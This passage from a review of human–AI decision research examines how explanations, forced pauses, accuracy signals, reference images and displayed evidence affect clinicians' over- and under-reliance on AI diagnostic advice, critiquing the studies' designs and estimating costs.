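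But the 2024 and 2025 results may not conflict. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that the 2024 experiment was compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 3, so a true gain of 2 points would fit both experiments. The 2025 gain of 2.8 points amounted to less than half an image per dermatologist. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker, the gain was 2.3 points and was not significant.

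Both experiments also showed the explanations last, on images that the participants had already diagnosed with plain AI advice. A second look alone could improve accuracy or confidence. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but that evidence comes from radiology. The 2025 experiment had no trust ratings, so it can't show whether trust and accuracy rose together.

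### Rejecting right advice

The 2024 melanoma experiment suggests how much accuracy clinicians can lose by rejecting correct advice. The AI was 81% accurate, while clinicians using it were 73.2% accurate. If the AI was wrong on 19% of the images they saw, the published agreement rates imply the following results per 100 images.

| | AI advice alone | Explanation added |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 14 |
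| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 13 |
| Correct diagnoses | 72 | 73 |

The clinicians missed slightly more correct diagnoses through under-reliance (rejecting right advice) than through over-reliance (following wrong advice), both with and without explanations. They followed most of the wrong advice, 63% without explanations and 68% with them, but the AI gave right advice about four times as often, so they had many more chances to reject right advice.

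On these estimates, the explanation raised accuracy by 1.8 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. By the threshold formula in the section on measurement, the explanation breaks even at an AI accuracy of about 73%, so with this AI it produced a slight net gain. The loss on wrong advice was not significant, and the true effect could be anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 11. The calculation also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad.

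In other studies, clinicians made too little use of good advice. Jackson and colleagues describe a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians did no better at diagnostic reasoning with access to a chatbot, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians. Jackson and colleagues also cite hospital trials in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. One of these trials concerned preventing blood clots in hospitalised children.

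Experts may be especially likely to reject good advice. In Jackson and colleagues' review, four of the five studies that compared attitudes by expertise found that experts trusted the AI less or considered it less helpful than other clinicians did. In four of 11 studies of behaviour, experts followed the AI's advice less often, while the other seven found no clear relationship between expertise and following advice. This caution protects experts when the AI is wrong, but they benefit less from advice that would correct their own mistakes.

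Clinicians can also lose too much trust in an AI after it makes a mistake. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply when they saw an error, even though the AI was still performing as well as expected. An explanation that restored some trust might help these clinicians, as long as they could still recognise the next error.

### More explanation, and a problem of order

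Rezaeian and colleagues tested whether adding more explanation raises trust or accuracy. They had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, read breast images without AI and then with increasing amounts of explanation. The table gives estimates from the study's statistical model for the four conditions with AI.

| Support | Accuracy | Trust in the advice | Perceived accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
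| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| Probabilities added | 74.1% | 2.98 | 2.71 |
| Tumour location added | 66.3% | 3.09 | 3.00 |
| Location with confidence levels | 66.8% | 2.89 | 2.79 |

Clinicians' accuracy was significantly lower, by about 7 points, in both conditions that showed the tumour's location. Trust hardly changed, and none of the differences were significant. Trust was highest where accuracy was lowest, but by so little that this is weak evidence of a gap. The clearer finding is that clinicians made more mistakes when they saw the tumour's location but trusted the AI about as much and rated it about as accurate, so neither measure revealed the extra mistakes.

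Even in those two conditions, clinicians were significantly more accurate than without AI. A study that tested only the most detailed version against no AI would therefore have reported that explanations help.

However, every clinician went through the conditions in the same order, so the drop may have other causes. By the time they saw the tumour's location, they had already read 30 images and may have been tired. Practice could also have improved their performance and hidden a larger drop. Each condition had only ten images, so if the sets differed, a few hard cases or one extra AI error in the later sets could account for much of the difference. Researchers can separate these effects from the effect of the explanation by varying the order and rotating the images between conditions.

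The neurosurgeon study and both melanoma experiments also introduced explanations last. Fatigue would make explanations look worse than they are, while a second look at the same images would make explanations look better. Ud Din and colleagues rate the neurosurgeon study and Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment as having a low risk of bias, but a fixed order is a serious weakness in a comparison of explanations.

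In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners in China 40 lung disease cases each, with advice from a simulated conversational AI. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read each case before the advice appeared. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with important passages highlighted. The AI made errors either rarely or more often.

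The format of the explanation affected the 22 doctors' trust but had no measurable effect on their accuracy. They trusted highlighted text most and also preferred it, although the researchers had expected doctors to trust it least and decision trees most. The AI's reliability did affect accuracy, which was 97.5% when the AI made few errors and 95.5% when it made more. Because accuracy was so high, the doctors may have had no room to improve with the format they trusted most. Together they made about 11 mistakes with the more reliable AI and 20 with the less reliable one, which is too few to compare four formats.

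The high scores also mean that the doctors seldom rejected correct advice or ended up following wrong advice. Choosing from three possible diagnoses probably made the cases easier than they would be in practice. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment compares explanation formats but doesn't measure the effect of having an explanation. Hospitals still have reason to check how often an AI is wrong before considering how it explains its advice.

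### From test cases to clinics

Almost all of these results come from clinicians who judged prepared cases on a screen. This lets researchers repeat the same case under different conditions and know the right answer. But the participants can't examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether the symptoms change, and no patient is harmed if they are wrong. In a clinic, an explanation might prompt a doctor to take a second look or ask a colleague, and an experiment that records only a final answer would miss that.

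The mix of cases also differs from clinical practice. In the 2025 melanoma experiment, half of the images showed melanomas, and every mole had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. In a clinic, most moles are clearly harmless. An explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept a diagnosis of melanoma could look helpful in the experiment but lead to many unnecessary biopsies in practice.

A single session also can't show how trust develops. Clinicians might learn where a system fails, or stop reading its explanations after the first few weeks. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to tell whether their trust came to match the AI's performance.

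The few studies in real clinics have had conflicting results. Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians an AI's predictions and heat maps as they read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have ignored good advice or already reached the same conclusions. By contrast, a study of ultrasound scans for narrowed neck arteries found that an explainable AI improved diagnosis across three medical centres.

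Ud Din and colleagues count four studies in real or nearly real clinical settings, including these two. Two of the four, one of them the neck-artery study, measured both trust and decisions directly. But neither is among the eight studies with a low risk of bias or the six that tested safety directly, so a hospital can't learn from them whether its doctors would trust an AI error more when it comes with an explanation.

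Evidence on patient outcomes is even scarcer. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in Strong and colleagues' review measured outcomes such as deaths, complications or asthma attacks. A gain in diagnostic accuracy may not help patients if the hospital has no staff to act on the result or no treatment to offer.

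## Interface changes that reduce over-reliance

A hospital that buys an AI system usually can't make it more accurate, but may be able to change when the system's advice appears and what appears with it. Researchers have tried delaying the advice, showing where the AI tends to go wrong, and giving people evidence to check.

### Deciding, waiting or asking first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that stops people from accepting advice straight away. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for an ingredient high in carbohydrates. In one version, participants chose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked for it. Other participants got the suggestion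 and an explanation immediately.

People followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing designs than with immediate explanations but, in a reversal of the trust–accuracy gap, gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject these designs. The forcing designs also gave the most help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and less to those who may have needed it more.

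In the checking model, a forced wait reduces the time people save by not checking, though it doesn't make checking easier. Answering first gives them their own answer to compare with the advice. However, the participants weren't clinicians, and the evidence that answering first helps clinicians is weak. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, physicians who answered before reading an AI text were less likely to miss all of its errors, but the difference was not significant after adjustment.

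Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, built the same step into a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. When their first answer was right, they abandoned it for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. Because every team answered before seeing the AI answers, the tournament can't show whether answering first kept that rate low.

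Answering before seeing the AI's answer can also make an error harder to correct. When a team was wrong and one of the two AI systems agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A doctor who has already written "pneumonia" may take the software's agreement as confirmation, even if both are wrong. Answering first mainly helps when the doctor and the software disagree.

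### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

Software can also show how often it has been right on cases like the current one. For example, it might be right on 80% of chest X-rays overall but on only 62% of those from portable machines. A doctor who sees the lower figure has a reason to check a portable X-ray more carefully.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Wang and four co-authors, recommends this kind of signal for clinical software. The article draws on a study of 272 people in which showing the AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. That study is almost certainly the one in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which also reports 272 participants and shares four authors with the 2026 article.

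The participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians. They read a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus. The AI was right on 32 of the 40, and participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

Behzad and colleagues produced the signal by training a second, simpler model to predict where the first one made mistakes. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for the relevant group. The signal could tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones with only 66% accuracy. The researchers chose the cases so that the signal was below 80%, which served as a warning, for half of the AI's errors and was falsely reassuring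 for the other half. They did the same for the confidence scores that another group of participants saw.

The table shows the results for the four groups that received AI advice. The last three columns divide the odds of following the advice by the odds in the group that saw only the AI's answer, so 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct decisions | Right advice | Wrong advice, reassuring signal | Wrong advice, warning signal |
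|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Correct 80% of the time" | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

People who worked without AI were right 78.0% of the time, and only the groups shown a confidence score or the AI's accuracy on similar cases did significantly better. A fairer comparison is with the group shown only the AI's answer, which the similar-case group beat by only 2.5 points. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, this difference could be due to chance. The group shown a plain confidence score did at least as well as the similar-case group.

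Stating the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made people more willing to agree with it in general. The odds of following its advice rose by about a third whether the advice was right or wrong, although the rise for wrong advice was not significant. The two case-by-case signals made people less likely to follow errors that came with a warning and more likely to follow errors that came with reassurance. These effects largely cancelled out, so neither signal significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice overall. Most of the improvement came from people following right advice more often.

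In Wang and co-authors' study, people were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but confident if they saw the similar-case signal than if they saw only the AI's answer. The confidence score raised the odds further, but the difference between the score and the signal was not significant. Wang and co-authors write that the signal was especially valuable in these cases, but it looks better only when compared with the confidence score.

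Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI better. Trust ratings also did not differ significantly between groups, so a questionnaire would not have detected the improvement. Wang and co-authors infer that people learn when to trust a system by using it rather than by having it explained. They may be right, but their participants received immediate feedback on 50 decisions in a row, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right and sometimes never finds out.

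When a hospital runs several AI systems, 90% confidence from one may not mean the same as 90% from another. In Gor and colleagues' study, quiz teams that revised an answer because of the confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. The hospital would need to put the scores on a common scale by checking each system against results from its own patients.

### Giving people something to check

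In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) let doctors compare the patient's X-ray with known examples of the AI's diagnosis. The 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 chest X-rays and chose from 14 possible findings. For three of the films, the software showed its diagnosis beside four X-rays on which other physicians had confirmed the same finding. The AI was right on two-thirds of the films.

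| Support | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four reference X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The reference X-rays came with a 5-point gain when the AI was right and no change when it was wrong, though each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. One possible reason for the lack of change when the AI was wrong is that the reference X-rays showed only the diagnosis it had suggested. If the AI wrongly suggests fluid around the lung, four examples of fluid may help a doctor see that the patient's X-ray doesn't match, but they don't show what the right diagnosis would look like.

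The experiment was also a poor test of over-reliance. Physicians did just as badly on the same type of film without AI, which suggests that the films the AI misread were hard for everyone. Because physicians would have read few of these films correctly anyway, wrong advice could lower their measured accuracy only slightly. Their confidence in their diagnoses barely changed with the type of support or with whether the AI was right.

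When an AI bases its advice on written sources, the software can show those sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to judge an AI's verdicts on claims that fact-checkers had investigated, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two source documents for each claim, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. This appears to be the experiment behind the trust correlations in the section on measurement.

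| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 3.80 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 3.88 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 3.32 |

People opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation to read, and they found the explanations helpful. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts, so the reduced checking did no clear harm in this case. The explanations quoted the sources, which may have let people notice a mismatch without reading everything. But with longer or more technical documents, someone might miss that a quotation is out of context.

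Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helped people judge the AI critically, but their experiment can't test this because every group had the evidence. It shows that people will use evidence when it is easy to reach. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources. A hospital system that quotes the relevant guideline on the same screen may therefore prompt more checking than one that links to a journal.

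Evidence can also make the AI's answer unnecessary. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. Several participants read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute limit per claim to direct attention back to it. A doctor who reads all the evidence may get the right answer but save no time by using the AI.

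Gor and colleagues found that quiz teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so those with citations may have come from better systems or accompanied easier questions, which could account for the difference. The teams gave explanations as their reason for only 4.4% of revisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems.

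The tournament also suggests why citations can mislead. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested which predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that people would choose the explanation. Good understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were among the best predictors of a right answer. People tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Only grounding in evidence was among the top six predictors of both. An AI could therefore become more persuasive by adding quotations without becoming more accurate.

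### Watching an AI use tools

AI agents can search medical guidelines, use clinical calculators and examine parts of an image before they answer. If the software displays these steps, a doctor can check some of them directly. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. The agent first considered adenosine, the usual treatment, then looked up its safety in asthma, found a warning and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor could confirm the warning without redoing the rest of the reasoning.

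Three physicians ranked answers to 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. Each case had three answers, one each from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The study counted an answer as trusted if it was ranked first. Over-reliance meant ranking a wrong answer first.

| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 205 | 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
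| Right answers | 110 | 70 |
| Right answers not ranked first | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The totals in the table follow from the published percentages. The 23.9% is a share of the agent's wrong answers only. Physicians ranked 154 of the agent's answers first, and 49 of those (about 32%) were wrong.

Neither figure shows how often physicians would act on bad advice, because they had to rank one of the three answers first even if all were wrong. The agent's over-reliance rate was only 3.5 points lower than that of the same model without tools, a difference that by a rough calculation could easily be due to chance. Yan and colleagues report a significant difference, but it combines both kinds of error and comes mainly from right answers that physicians ranked lower.

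The agent's greater accuracy could explain much of the difference in how physicians ranked the answers. It was right in 34.9% of cases, compared with about 22% for the model without tools. The study had no condition in which the agent's tool use was hidden from physicians, so it can't isolate the effect of seeing it.

The physicians preferred the agent's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases, but the agent gave only 110 right answers, so at least 155 of the reasoning records they preferred ended in a wrong answer. Their most common reason for trusting the agent was that it cited literature or guidelines. The agent can misapply a genuine citation, and the physicians noticed this in only 15 cases.

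These were difficult cases and the answers date from June 2025, so current systems would probably make fewer errors. They may also be harder to inspect. Yan and colleagues chose o3 partly because newer models no longer showed users each tool and intermediate step.

### Evidence for and against several diagnoses

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he called "evaluative AI". The software gives evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the person to choose, instead of recommending one. For the patient with a cough and fever, it might show which signs on the X-ray support pneumonia, which count against it, and how the same signs bear on collapsed lung tissue or fluid overload.

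Showing several possible diagnoses removes the single recommendation that a doctor could accept without thinking, and it may keep other possibilities in view. But the software could still miss a sign or give too much weight to a misleading one. It also has to choose which diagnoses to show, and if it leaves out the right one, the doctor may stop looking for it.

Two experiments described earlier tested related ideas. In Palod and colleagues' small study, people accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw no explanation, although the AI still gave an answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the list of five diagnoses produced the most over-reliance. The list still gave radiologists a first choice to accept and no arguments against it, so listing alternatives may not be enough to make people weigh them.

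### What these changes cost

Suppose making doctors wait 20 seconds before they see software's advice leads them to reject ten more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also two more of every 100 right ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, doctors catch three more errors in 100 cases and lose 1.4 right answers, so the pause helps. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they catch one more error and lose 1.8 right answers. The pause then lowers overall accuracy and takes 33 minutes of doctors' time for each extra error they catch.

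Forcing could still be worthwhile if the errors that doctors catch are much more dangerous than the ones they add. In this example, the caught errors would need to be at least 1.8 times as harmful on average, before counting the lost time. As the AI improves, forcing becomes harder to justify unless it rarely makes doctors reject correct advice.

A hospital could lose less time and accuracy by using pauses only when the software has a poor record on similar cases. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a warning appears on five of its ten errors and 15 of its right answers. Pausing on only those 20 cases would take less than seven minutes in total. Doctors would catch 0.5 more errors and lose 0.3 right answers, so the small loss of accuracy would become a small gain. But people in Behzad and colleagues' experiment were more likely to follow errors that came without a warning, which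 could cancel the gain.

The effect of forcing may also wear off. A doctor who must enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could learn to type the first thing that comes to mind, and one who must wait could use the time to answer a message. Experiments that last 15 or 30 minutes can't detect this. Gor and colleagues' quiz teams got better with practice. When the two AI systems disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. But they could see which systems had been right, and they played for only about two hours at a time.

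Others would move much of the checking away from users. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that qualified experts should test and certify AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of relying on explanations to earn users' trust. Certification wouldn't take time from each consultation and could identify groups of patients for whom the system does badly, but doctors couldn't use it to determine whether the system is wrong about a particular patient.

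### Rules that count on human review

Regulators in Europe and the United States both expect people to catch some of an AI's errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). In its January guidance, described in the background section, the FDA likewise expects clinicians to review the basis for advice from software it does not regulate. Knowing about automation bias and being able to review the basis for advice may not be enough to catch errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse when the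 advice contained errors. The physicians in Solomon and colleagues' study had reference X-rays to compare but were no more accurate when the AI was wrong. A developer could therefore meet these expectations with an interface that lets clinicians check for errors but doesn't make them more likely to find them.
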